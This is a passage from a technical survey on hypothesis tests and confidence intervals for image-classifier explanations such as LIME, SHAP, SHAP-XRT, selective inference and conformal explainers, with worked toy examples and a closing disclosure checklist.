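Testing whether a coefficient is zero tests the surrogate, not the classifier. With LIME's default bandwidth, superpixel D can therefore have a significant coefficient even though the toy classifier ignores it. Several other tests use no surrogate and compare the classifier's outputs when a region has its real content with its outputs when that content is replaced. Others use the classifier only to choose a region and then test the image itself. A significant result can therefore mean very different things, depending on the null hypothesis.

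### Filling a region with plausible content

Many of these tests build on the conditional randomization test, which the statistician Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its null hypothesis is that a feature gives no further information about the outcome once one knows the other features. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether age helps to predict a disease beyond blood pressure and weight. A program gives each patient an artificial age, drawn from the ages of people with similar blood pressure and weight. It does this K times and measures the association between age and disease in the real data and in each artificial copy. If the null hypothesis is true, the real ages are just one more draw, so the real data are equally likely to rank anywhere among the K + 1 datasets. The p-value is

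p = (1 + number of copies with an association at least as strong) / (K + 1)

This null hypothesis is of little use for a classifier's output because it is practically always false. A network calculates its output exactly from the pixels, so almost any change to a patch changes the output slightly. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, therefore test whether a region has an unusually strong effect. Their null hypothesis is that the output for the real image is no higher than expected with plausible random content in the region. They keep the rest of the image, fill the region K times with generated content, and count how often the output is at least as high as for the original image. The same formula then gives the p-value.

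The p-value indicates how unusual a region's effect is among plausible alternatives, not how large the effect is. Suppose a generator paints over one superpixel of the toy photograph at a time, with K = 99 replacements for each. At A's position it never produces anything like a dog's ears, so the output always falls from 1.00 to 0.20 and the p-value is 0.01. At D's position the output always stays at 1.00, so the p-value is 1. At C's position a quarter of the replacements contain a convincing muzzle and leave the output at 1.00, while the rest lower it to 0.40. The p-value is therefore about 0.26, even though losing the muzzle lowers the output by 0.60. A region whose replacement always lowered the output by only 0.001 would have a p-value of 0.01.

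The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1). Testing 60 superpixels with a Bonferroni correction therefore requires at least 1,199 replacements for each, or about 72,000 generated images. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues developed a faster test that generates one replacement per region and pools many regions. For each region it calculates z, the original output minus the output with the replacement. If the real content is just another random draw, z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The program selects all regions with z of at least z*, the smallest cut-off for which

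(1 + number of regions with z ≤ −z*) / (number of regions with z ≥ z*) ≤ 0.20

The test is meant to limit the false discovery rate to 20 per cent. Because the numerator is at least 1, the test selects either no regions or at least five, so it suits a collection of images better than a single photograph.

Burns and colleagues applied the faster test to 50 ImageNet images classified by Inception v3, a convolutional network, and used an inpainting model to generate the replacements. The test selected 72 of the 222 boxes they drew by hand and 50 of the 169 proposed by an object detector. The 20 per cent limit holds if the z values are independent, but boxes in the same image share the same original output. For such cases the researchers proved only a weaker limit, 20 per cent multiplied by the largest number of boxes in any image. With 222 boxes in 50 images, at least one image had five or more,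 so this limit is at least 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. In their simulations, however, the false discovery rate exceeded 20 per cent in only one of 16 combinations of data, model and test, where it was 21.2 per cent.

A user can look at the replacements to see why the test selected a region. In one photograph, painting over an airship lowered the probability of "airship" from 0.97 to 0.05. Painting over an empty patch of sky lowered it to 0.81, because the inpainting model had produced something unrealistic, and the test selected the sky as well. The position of the boxes also affected the selections. When Burns and colleagues shifted the detector's boxes diagonally by one pixel, on average 75 per cent of the boxes selected in either of two versions were selected in both.

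In a photograph of two impalas, LIME highlighted the left one and the new test selected the right one. Painting over the left impala hardly changed the output, which Burns and colleagues take as a sign that LIME had highlighted something the network did not use. But the right impala was still visible. LIME hides superpixels at random, so its coefficients also reflect images in which the right impala is partly or wholly hidden and the left one may matter much more.

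### SHAP-XRT

A region's effect can thus depend on what else is visible, which is why SHAP averages it over all possible sets of other regions. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) constructs a separate test for each set. The null hypothesis for superpixel i and set S is that showing i does not change the distribution of the classifier's output when the superpixels in S are already visible. The output has a distribution because random content fills the hidden superpixels. In theory, this content should be drawn from what is plausible given the visible part.

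1. Keep S and superpixel i, fill the rest with random content, and record the output t.

2. Keep only S, fill the rest (including i) with random content, and record the output. Do this K times.

3. Calculate p = (1 + number of outputs from step 2 that are at least t) / (K + 1).

If the null hypothesis is true, t is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 outputs, so the p-value is valid. The test is one-sided and detects superpixels that raise the output. If S contains every superpixel except i, the test is the same as Burns and colleagues' first test.

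The connection with SHAP comes from the marginal contribution. Let Γ be the difference between a random output with i shown and one without it, and let γ be its mean, which is the marginal contribution that SHAP uses for this set. The expected p-value is (1 + K × P)/(K + 1), where P is the probability that Γ is zero or negative. Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so 1 − Γ is never negative. By Markov's inequality, such a quantity is 1 or more with a probability no greater than its mean, so P is at most 1 − γ. Therefore

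expected p-value ≤ 1 − γ × K/(K + 1)

For a negative γ, Teneggi and colleagues also prove a lower limit:

expected p-value ≥ (1 + Kγ²) / (K + 1)

With many draws, a contribution above 0.95 ensures an expected p-value below 0.05, and a contribution below −0.22 ensures one above 0.05. Contributions between these values are inconclusive. The expected p-value is an average over repeated tests, so a single p-value can fall on the other side of 0.05.

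The upper limit can be far from the actual p-value. If every hidden superpixel in the toy photograph has a fixed replacement, revealing A first always raises the output from 0.10 to 0.30. With K = 99, the p-value is 0.01, but the limit based on A's contribution of 0.20 is 0.80. A contribution of 0.0001 would also give a p-value of 0.01, because without random content any increase puts the output above all 99 comparisons. Teneggi and colleagues show that the same happens with random content if each recorded output is an average over very many fills. The p-value then indicates only whether the contribution is positive.

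### What a SHAP value alone can show

Teneggi and colleagues also combine the tests for all sets. The combined null hypothesis is that showing superpixel i never changes the distribution of the output, whatever else is visible. Rejecting it means that i has an effect for at least one set. An average of p-values is not itself a valid p-value, but twice the average is, however the tests depend on one another. With SHAP's weights for the average, the limit becomes

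expected p-value ≤ 2 × (1 − φ × K/(K + 1))

where φ is the SHAP value. To ensure an expected p-value of 0.05, φ must be at least 0.975, so the superpixel has to produce almost the entire output by itself. For A, with a SHAP value of 0.40, the limit is about 1.2 and therefore useless.

The combined test can miss a region that matters partly because it averages p-values. With fixed replacements and K = 99, C's p-value is 0.01 for the sets that contain both A and B, which have a total weight of 1/3, and 1 for all the others. Twice the weighted average is 1.34, so the test misses C even though the 0.60 interaction depends on C. A Bonferroni correction would detect C with K = 199, because the smallest p-value is then 0.005 and multiplying it by the eight possible sets gives 0.04. This correction is impractical with 60 superpixels, because it would have to cover 2⁵⁹ sets.

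A SHAP value can provide more direct evidence against the combined null hypothesis. If a superpixel never changes the distribution of the output, its SHAP value is zero. A confidence interval that excludes zero is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, provided that the interval covers the variation from both the random masks and the random content. With fixed replacements and 100 masks, A's SHAP value is almost eight standard errors from zero. The requirement of 0.975 comes from using the p-values of the separate tests. The same argument does not work for LIME coefficients when the weights are unequal, as D's nonzero target value shows.

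The reverse does not hold, because effects can cancel. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.50, plus 0.30 if exactly one of A and B is visible. A raises the output by 0.30 when B is hidden and lowers it by 0.30 when B is visible, so its SHAP value is zero. The test for the empty set would detect the effect.

### SHAP-XRT on images

In their first image experiment, Teneggi and colleagues generated pictures with four patches and trained two small networks to detect whether any patch contained a cross. They varied the noise and the number of training images, treated 1 − γ as if it were a p-value, and measured how often it fell below 0.05 for patches that affected the output. The result depends on the network as well as the picture, because a network that has not learned to recognise crosses will produce small contributions even for a patch that contains one.

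They also trained ResNet18 to detect trophozoites, a growth stage of the malaria parasite, in photographs of blood smears. It was more than 99 per cent accurate on 228 validation images. They divided each photograph into quadrants, so there were only eight sets to which each quadrant could be added, and they could calculate every marginal contribution exactly. In a photograph with one infected cell, the quadrant containing it had a SHAP value of about 1 and all eight p-values were close to zero. In another, two quadrants contained infected cells and each had a SHAP value of about 0.5. For either quadrant, the tests rejected the null hypothesis only for the four sets without the other infected quadrant. In the other four sets, that quadrant was already enough for a positive result, so adding the second made no difference. The limit for the combined test was therefore about 1, although its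 null hypothesis was clearly false.

A third photograph, with six trophozoites and 16 regions, required 32,768 tests per region. A region with a trophozoite was significant mainly when tested alongside regions without one, and an empty region was never significant. In all these photographs, Teneggi and colleagues replaced hidden regions with the average training image, not with randomly drawn, realistic content. The results illustrate well how contributions relate to p-values, but they do not show how the full test performs with such content.

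### Betting on concepts

A radiologist may care less about which pixels matter than about whether a classifier responds to the size or the spiky outline of a nodule. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test concepts of this kind. They use vision-language models, which represent images and text as lists of numbers called embeddings. The similarity between the embedding of an image and that of a word such as "stripes" measures how much of the concept the image contains. They test three null hypotheses:

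- Across many images, the output is independent of the amount of the concept.
- Across many images, the output is independent of the amount of the concept once one knows the amounts of the other concepts.
- For one particular image, fixing the concept at its observed amount does not change the distribution of the output, given a chosen set of other concepts.

For example, the output for "dog" may depend on "stick" across many photographs, but not among photographs with the same amounts of "tail" and "paws". Rejecting the hypothesis that the output is independent of a concept across photographs shows only that the two are associated. A linear classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept even when its weights are orthogonal to that concept, because the output and the concept score come from the same embedding.

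To test the third hypothesis, the program repeatedly draws two random embeddings, one with the concept fixed and one without, and runs the classifier on both. A function learned from earlier rounds scores the two outputs, and the difference between the scores becomes a payoff between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the two outputs are interchangeable, so the payoff is zero on average. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in each round:

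new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff)

If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The program can therefore check the wealth after every round and reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

A stronger effect usually leads to an earlier rejection. With a constant stake of 0.5, a constant payoff of 0.2 would multiply the wealth by 1.1 in each round, so it would reach 20 after 32 rounds. With a payoff of 0.4, it would reach 20 after 17 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by their rejection times, but they have no statistical guarantee for the ranking. To limit the false discovery rate across 20 concepts to 5 per cent, they raise the threshold to 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second and 133 for the third. The limit holds regardless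 of how the concepts depend on one another.

In simulations with up to 1,000 samples per test, Teneggi and Sulam found that stronger relationships led to earlier rejections. But with a linear scoring function, the test of the second hypothesis never rejected, however strong the relationship was. A failure to reject can therefore mean that the scoring function was unable to detect the kind of relationship present. Testing the second and third hypotheses also requires realistic random draws of concepts or embeddings, which the program has to approximate from data.

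### Regions that the classifier has chosen

The tests so far compare classifier outputs. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) instead uses the classifier to choose a region and then tests whether the image is unusual there. It chooses the region with class activation mapping (CAM), which combines the network's last feature maps into a heatmap without calculating SHAP values, LIME coefficients or gradients. The region is all the pixels whose heatmap value exceeds a threshold. One null hypothesis is that, apart from noise, the average pixel value in the region is the same in this image as in a reference image, such as a scan of a healthy brain. Another is that, apart from noise, every pixel in the region has the same value in both images.

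An ordinary test overstates significance because the same noise affects both the choice of region and the comparison. The same problem arises when a user tests only the top five coefficients. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with results from hypothetical images for which the network would have chosen the same region.

Miwa and colleagues' program varies the difference between the two images' averages while keeping everything else about the images fixed. Networks built from operations such as convolution, max-pooling and ReLU are piecewise linear, so the program can calculate which differences would leave the region unchanged. Suppose the observed difference is 2.5 standard errors, which gives an ordinary p-value of 0.012. If the network would choose the same region only for differences between 2 and 3 standard errors, the selective p-value is calculated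 from only that part of the normal curve. About 23 per cent of the area between 2 and 3 lies beyond 2.5, so the selective p-value is 0.23.

Miwa and colleagues tried the method on brain scans. For one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 to two decimal places and the selective p-value was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002. In simulated images of pure noise, the selective test kept false positives at the intended 5 per cent, but the ordinary test did not. The method assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent between pixels, with a known variance.

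A related test compares the average pixel value inside the region with the average outside it in the same image. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) uses this test to demonstrate a faster calculation, which narrows the p-value step by step and can stop once it is clearly above or below 0.05. The paper also uses CAM, and ordinary tests again produced too many false positives on pure noise.

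All these null hypotheses are claims about the image. If D were an unusually bright patch and a heatmap happened to highlight it, the test could give a significant result even though the toy classifier ignores D. The method can help a doctor decide whether a highlighted area differs from healthy tissue, but it cannot show that the area influenced the prediction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a null hypothesis about the network itself, that a network with randomized weights would produce an equally strong finding. Its evidence comes from probing, in which researchers train a small model to read information from a network's internal activity. In probing experiments, the test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects. For SHAP or LIME, one could recalculate a superpixel's coefficient for many randomized networks and count how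 often it is at least as large as the trained network's coefficient. A significant result would show that the coefficient depends on what the network has learned.

### Keeping enough of the image to preserve the prediction

A user may want to know which parts of an image are enough for the classifier to reach the same prediction. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, control how often the regions in an explanation are enough. Their method works with any scores for pixels or superpixels and needs a set of calibration images. For each calibration image, the program keeps only the regions that score at or above a threshold, replaces the rest with fixed content, and finds the highest threshold at which the classifier still predicts the original class.

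If the toy classifier predicts "dog" whenever its output exceeds 0.50, the threshold for the SHAP values is 0.20. Keeping A, B and C gives an output of 1.00, while keeping only A and B gives 0.40.

From k calibration images, the program then chooses the highest overall threshold for which

(1 + number of calibration images whose own threshold is at least as high) / (k + 1) ≥ 0.95

For a new image, the rule keeps every region that scores at or above this overall threshold. If the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same population, then in about 95 per cent of cases the kept regions will include a set that is enough for the prediction. The rate can fall below 95 per cent by up to 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of calibration images. This shortfall is negligible here because each experiment used at least 936. The guarantee is an average over images, so it does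 not give a probability for any particular photograph.

Alkhatib and Lowry tested the method with ResNet50 classifiers and five ways of calculating scores. The table compares KernelSHAP with FastSHAP, a neural network trained to estimate SHAP values in a single step. It shows the average share of the image that the program kept and the share of test images that kept their predicted class. These results are for superpixels and a target of 95 per cent.

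| Dataset | KernelSHAP: image kept | Same class | FastSHAP: image kept | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals-10 | 94.5% | 95.7% | 24.4% | 93.0% |
| Dogs and Cats | 95.5% | 100% | 36.1% | 94.9% |
| Imagenette | 95.5% | 95.7% | 36.7% | 96.0% |
| Flowers 102 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 92.7% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 95.9% | 96.4% | 56.6% | 90.5% |

KernelSHAP met the target on all five datasets, but its explanations were nearly useless. The standard deviation of the share kept was about 20 percentage points, almost exactly what it would be if the program kept the whole image about 95 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. Even random scores can satisfy the guarantee if the program keeps enough of the image, so the size of the kept area is a better indication of how useful the scores are. FastSHAP did much better on that measure, except on Flowers 102.

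FastSHAP's result of 90.5 per cent on the pet photographs is more than five standard errors below the target, so chance is unlikely to explain it. When the method used individual pixels instead of superpixels, some results fell below 80 per cent. A likely reason is that the guarantee covers only whether the kept regions include a sufficient set. The program usually keeps other regions too, and these can change the prediction. A classifier might recognise a dog from its face alone but predict "tennis ball" when the ball beside it is also visible.

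A region may matter to the classifier even if hiding it leaves the prediction unchanged. In a photograph of two dogs, either dog could be enough for the classifier to predict "dog", so an explanation that keeps only one of them would not show that the classifier ignores the other.

The table lists what each method tests or guarantees and what one may conclude from a positive result.

| Method | Null hypothesis or guarantee | Source of randomness | What a positive result supports |
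|---|---|---|---|
| Generated replacements | The output is no higher than with plausible content in the region | Generated content | The region raises the output unusually far when the rest of the image is visible |
| SHAP-XRT, one set | Showing the region does not change the distribution of the output | Content of hidden regions | The region raises the output when that set is visible |
| SHAP-XRT, all sets | The same, for every set | Content of hidden regions | The region has an effect for at least one set |
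| Betting, one image | Fixing the concept does not change the distribution of the output | Random embeddings | The concept affects the output, given the other chosen concepts |
| Selective inference | The region's average pixel value equals that of a reference image or of the rest of the image | Pixel noise | The image is different there, whether or not the classifier uses it |
| Randomized networks | A network with random weights gives an equally strong finding | Network weights | The finding depends on what the network learned |
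| Conformal explainers | The kept regions include a sufficient set for about 95% of images | Calibration and new images | The kept regions are usually enough, though others may matter too |

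## How far do segmentation and masking choices move the coefficients?

Like many of the tests above, the coefficients depend on what fills a hidden region. Using more masks narrows a LIME coefficient's confidence interval, but the value it narrows around still depends on the segmentation, the replacement, the bandwidth and the scale of the classifier's output. Two users who make different choices can therefore get narrow, correct intervals that are far apart for the same patch of the same photograph.

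### When the replacement resembles the original

With equal weights, Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for a superpixel's target value is the mean output with the superpixel visible minus the mean output with it hidden. If the replacement looks like the original content, the classifier receives nearly the same images either way, so the coefficient is close to zero however important the region is. In the toy photograph, a replacement that leaves C recognisable changes LIME's target values from 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0 to 0.50, 0.40, 0 and 0.

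Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A superpixel's coefficient is then the sum, over its pixels, of the weight times the difference between the original and replacement values. Suppose a superpixel has 200 pixels with an average brightness of 0.8, and each pixel has a weight of 0.0025. With black as the replacement, the coefficient is 200 × 0.0025 × 0.8 = 0.40. With the superpixel's mean colour, the differences sum to zero, and so the coefficient is zero. LIME's linear model fits a linear classifier exactly, so every run would return zero with a standard error of zero.

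By default, LIME uses quickshift to group pixels of similar colour and then replaces them with their average, so a hidden segment can still look much like the original. Switching to another fixed colour does not always help. *Inpainting Insights* describes a photograph of a band-aid for which LIME failed to rank the band-aid first with any of eight fixed replacements, including black and the mean colour of the superpixel, the whole image or the neighbouring superpixels. A fixed colour can fail because it resembles the original, or because the outline of the hidden patch still reveals what was there.

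### Segmentation, bandwidth and output scale

A superpixel's coefficient can change even if the superpixel stays the same. If a coarser segmentation merges A and B, C's target value under equal weights doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, because C's effect now depends on one other superpixel being visible instead of two. With the original segmentation, switching from equal weights to LIME's default bandwidth of 0.25 raises C's target value from 0.15 to 0.27.

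The output scale also affects the coefficients. The log odds of a probability of 1.00 are infinite, so suppose the toy classifier's output for the full photograph is 0.99. On the log-odds scale, the target values of A, B and C are 2.42, 1.88 and 1.25. C's coefficient is about half of A's, compared with 43 per cent on the probability scale. If the output were 0.999 instead, the probability-scale coefficients would hardly change, but A's log-odds coefficient would rise to 2.99.

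With several classes, the sign of a coefficient can depend on whether it is calculated for the class's probability or its raw score. A network usually calculates a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose "dog" and "tennis ball" both have a score of 2 and all other classes are negligible, so each has a probability of 0.50. If hiding the ball lowers the "tennis ball" score to 0 and leaves the "dog" score at 2, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.88. The ball then has a negative coefficient for the probability of "dog" and a coefficient of zero for the raw "dog" score.

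### Grey patches and generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, introduced LIME-G, which fills hidden superpixels using the inpainting network DeepFill. They compared it with a version of LIME that uses grey patches, on 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. For each image they ran both methods with five random sets of 500 masks, once with 50 superpixels and once with 150. The table gives the average rank correlation between heatmaps from different sets of masks.

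| Images | Superpixels | LIME, grey | LIME-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 150 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Places365 | 50 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Places365 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Their explanation is that grey patches often push the class probability close to zero no matter which superpixels are hidden, which leaves the regression little to fit. In a sample of 100,000 grey-masked images, the classifier assigned about a fifth to three classes (jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom). With generated content instead of grey, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

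Agarwal and Nguyen also compared heatmaps made with 50 and 150 superpixels, and found much closer agreement for LIME-G than for grey-patch LIME. But with 150 superpixels and 500 masks, two grey-patch runs with identical settings had a correlation of only 0.16, so mask-sampling error alone would make the two segmentations appear to disagree. The comparison therefore does not measure how far the segmentation moved the target values.

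The repeated runs in *Inpainting Insights* gave the opposite order. The average rank correlation between pairs of runs, converted from Kendall's W, was 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI (the paper's own inpainting method) and 0.69 for LIME-G. Several differences between the two studies could explain the reversal. *Inpainting Insights* used each superpixel's mean colour instead of a uniform grey, explained a different network and compared only the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients. Those ten are easier to rank consistently than a whole heatmap with many near-zero values.

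*Inpainting Insights* suggests why generated content might make LIME less repeatable. A fixed colour is the same in every masked image, but an inpainting network's fill depends on everything still visible. If one half of an object is hidden, the network may restore it, but if both halves are hidden, the object disappears. This interaction between superpixels adds to the misfit. LILI also extends each hidden area by a few pixels, so hiding one superpixel alters the edges of its neighbours.

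### Repeatability and faithfulness

Repeatable coefficients are not necessarily faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what affects the classifier's output. If A and B form one superpixel and C's replacement leaves C recognisable, the toy classifier becomes exactly linear. Every run then gives C a coefficient of zero, even though losing C's real content would lower the output by 0.60.

*Inpainting Insights* measured faithfulness with a saliency score. For each explanation, the program crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring regions, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. The score is

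log(share of the image in the crop, or 0.05 if larger) − log(class probability for the crop)

Lower scores are better because they mean a small crop is enough for a confident prediction. LIME, the most repeatable method, had the worst average at −1.63. LIME-G averaged between −1.64 and −1.74 and LILI between −1.69 and −1.82, depending on how far the hidden areas extended. These differences are small compared with the variation across the 100 photographs, since the interquartile range of the scores was more than 1 for every method. They are weak evidence that LILI is more faithful, and they don't support the idea that the most repeatable method is the best.

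*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* shows the same thing more clearly. It applies LIME to a ResNet-50 network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices, budgets and forms, and it blacks out the hidden regions. Two of its segmentations come from standard superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC. The others include a 4 by 4 grid and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around each piece of text. The insertion score starts with a hidden page, restores the regions from most to least important and averages the class probability along the way, so higher is better. The deletion score averages the class probability as regions are hidden in the same order, so lower is better.

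| Segmentation | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

The grid was the most repeatable, but the text boxes had better insertion and deletion scores. The grid's sixteen large squares are easy to rank consistently, but each can contain both a decisive line of text and a lot of blank paper.

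The choice of segmentation also affected whether LIME exposed a known flaw. Many pages in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal the document type, and earlier work had found that networks rely on them. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. The comparison favours the text boxes because SLIC had more regions to rank and the 15 pages were those where the text boxes had succeeded. Still, a user relying on SLIC would have missed this reliance on the code on most of these pages, and more masks would not have revealed it.

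*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) tested more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three older convolutional networks. It scored each explanation by hiding pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the least important and the other with the most important, and taking the difference between the two average probabilities. With one coefficient per region and the same soft-edged masks, replacing a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC superpixels raised LIME's average score from 15.0 to 17.4 per cent and SHAP's from 14.6 to 17.5. Switching between LIME and SHAP changed the score by at most 0.4 points. SLIC was set to produce about 49 regions, the same number as the grid, so the improvement probably comes from the regions' shapes. But the score depends only on the order of the pixels, so it does not show how far the coefficients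 moved.

### Are masked images a fair test?

A more basic objection applies to every target value in this section. A classifier learns from whole photographs, so its output for an image with half its patches missing is an extrapolation. The coefficients may therefore describe how the network reacts to damaged pictures rather than what it relies on in intact ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" when irrelevant areas were blacked out and the tumour was left visible.

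In 2022, Jain and colleagues measured how the colour used to replace hidden regions affects LIME. They explained ResNet-50's predictions with eight colours and compared the top regions for all 28 pairs. These regions agreed little more than those from random explanations, and hiding them changed the network's predictions no faster than hiding random regions. The study also tested a vision transformer that received only the visible patches, so the choice of colour could not cause disagreement. Removing this source of disagreement does not by itself make the explanations faithful, but hiding their top regions did change the transformer's predictions faster than hiding random ones.

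One response is to fill the masked regions with generated content, which can make the images more realistic but does not always do so. *Inpainting Insights* measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal activity on real and altered images and is lower when the altered images are more realistic. The distance was 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME's mean colours and 56.5 for LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting network. Even a good inpainting network may put the hidden object back. When three rose hips were masked but traces of their edges remained, LILI's network painted them in again, and removing them required a larger mask. The target value therefore depends on what the inpainting network has learned as well as on the classifier.

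Another reply is to train the classifier on masked images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. This works well if the user goes on to use the retrained network, but it does not explain the original one. Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, MCal, which leaves the network alone and corrects its raw scores:

corrected scores = W × raw scores + b

The program chooses the matrix W and the constants b to make predictions for masked images match those for the intact images as closely as possible. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP ranked regions more accurately after this correction. But the training target is the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour, so the correction can also counteract changes that hiding the tumour should cause. Because W and b are the same for every scan, the correction can remove a general bias towards "healthy" but not the network's response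 to a particular pattern of patches.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, also found that networks often give unreliable probabilities for masked images. Their method, ReCalX, recalibrates these probabilities while preserving the original predictions. The resulting explanations more closely matched object positions and human judgements. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the explanations show what the network relies on. For example, an explanation can highlight a whole dog when the network relies on the leash.

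Sarpong and Commey treat the replacement for masked patches as part of the question. In their view, it is correct for coefficients to depend on the replacement, and this is a fault only if researchers leave their choice unstated or present the result as the one true answer. "How does this network's output change when these patches turn black?" is a clear question, and a confidence interval for the answer is valid. But a doctor usually wants to know what the network relies on in an ordinary scan, and the answer for black patches may be a poor guide to that.

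### Measuring the effect of the choices

A user who has no strong reason to prefer one setting can try several. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis, which *One Model Many Scores* (2023) describes as repeating an analysis for every combination of reasonable choices and reporting the whole distribution of results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends doing the same for the settings of machine-learning models.

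Suppose the user lists two replacements, two segmentations and two weightings for the toy photograph before seeing any results. Filling C with black removes its content, while filling it with the mean colour leaves it recognisable. The table shows C's LIME coefficient for all eight combinations, with the half-width of a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1,000 masks.

| Replacement | Segmentation | Weights | C's target value | Half-width |
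|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A, B, C, D | Equal | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| Black | A, B, C, D | Bandwidth 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.024 |
| Black | A and B merged | Equal | 0.30 | 0.019 |
| Black | A and B merged | Bandwidth 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.019 |
| Mean colour | A, B, C, D | Equal | 0 | 0.019 |
| Mean colour | A, B, C, D | Bandwidth 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Mean colour | A and B merged | Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Mean colour | A and B merged | Bandwidth 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

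The user could report C's coefficient as 0.15 ± 0.02 for the first combination, with a range from 0 to 0.46 across all eight. Using ten times as many masks would narrow the interval to ± 0.006 but would not change the range. For a real photograph, each combination needs enough masks that its sampling error is small compared with the range. Otherwise, the range will also include random variation.

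*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) reviews methods for finding which choice matters most and warns that fitting a predictive model to the results can give misleading answers if the model fits poorly. A complete grid like this one needs no such model. Here the masking colour matters most. C's coefficient averages 0.30 with black and almost zero with the mean colour, and this difference accounts for 78 per cent of the variance among the eight values. The segmentation accounts for 6 per cent, the weights for 5 per cent and combinations of choices for the rest. The first thing to check is therefore whether the mean colour really hides C in the masked images.

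When segmentations divide a photograph differently, their superpixels don't correspond. One can still compare the heatmaps by choosing a region in advance, such as the dog's muzzle, and averaging the coefficients of its pixels under each segmentation. But each coefficient measures the effect of hiding a whole superpixel, so coefficients from large and small superpixels are not equivalent.

### Why the range is not a confidence interval

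A confidence interval relies on random sampling around a single target value, but the eight combinations are not a random sample and each has its own target value. The share of coefficients close to zero is not the probability that C is irrelevant, because it depends on which colours the user tries. Half the coefficients in the table are close to zero, and adding four more colours that left C recognisable would raise that share to five sixths without any change to the classifier. A narrow range can also give false reassurance, as it would have when all eight fixed replacements missed the band-aid.

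The user can instead state a probability for each combination and draw settings accordingly. If all eight are equally likely, C's coefficient has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.17, and mask sampling adds almost nothing to the standard deviation. With twenty random draws, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean would extend about 0.08 to either side. This interval is only for the average coefficient over those settings, and it depends on the stated probabilities. If black had a probability of 90 per cent, the mean would be 0.27. Such probabilities make sense if they describe something real, such as how often analysts in a particular field use each setting. Otherwise, the list of choices and the range are more informative.

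### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that report such coefficients, which they offer as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The table adapts the checklist to photographs.

| Item | What to state for a photograph |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The network, its training data, and whether the coefficients explain a probability or a raw score |
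| 2. Features and display | The segmentation algorithm, its settings and d; any smoothing, thresholds or hidden negative values in the heatmap |
| 3. Reference | The replacement colour, the inpainting network or the set of background images |
| 4. Meaning of "hidden" | Whether outputs come from one fixed replacement or an average over several; for LIME, the mask probabilities and bandwidth |
| 5. Sampling design | How the program draws masks or orders, and whether it pairs them |
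| 6. Mathematical properties | For example, that SHAP values add up to the change in output and LIME coefficients need not |
| 7. Approximation | n, random seeds, standard errors and any check for convergence |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the coefficients change when the network has random weights or learns from shuffled labels |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| 10. Known failures | Those likely in this case, such as unfamiliar masked images or a replacement that resembles the original |

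Confidence intervals belong under item 7, and the first five items specify the value those intervals estimate. Under the checklist, researchers state the choices they made, but not the results that other reasonable choices would have produced. They can add those results in one line that lists the alternatives they tried and the range of each important coefficient. They should also include a few masked images, because readers can often see at a glance that a replacement has hidden nothing or that an inpainting network has painted the object back in.

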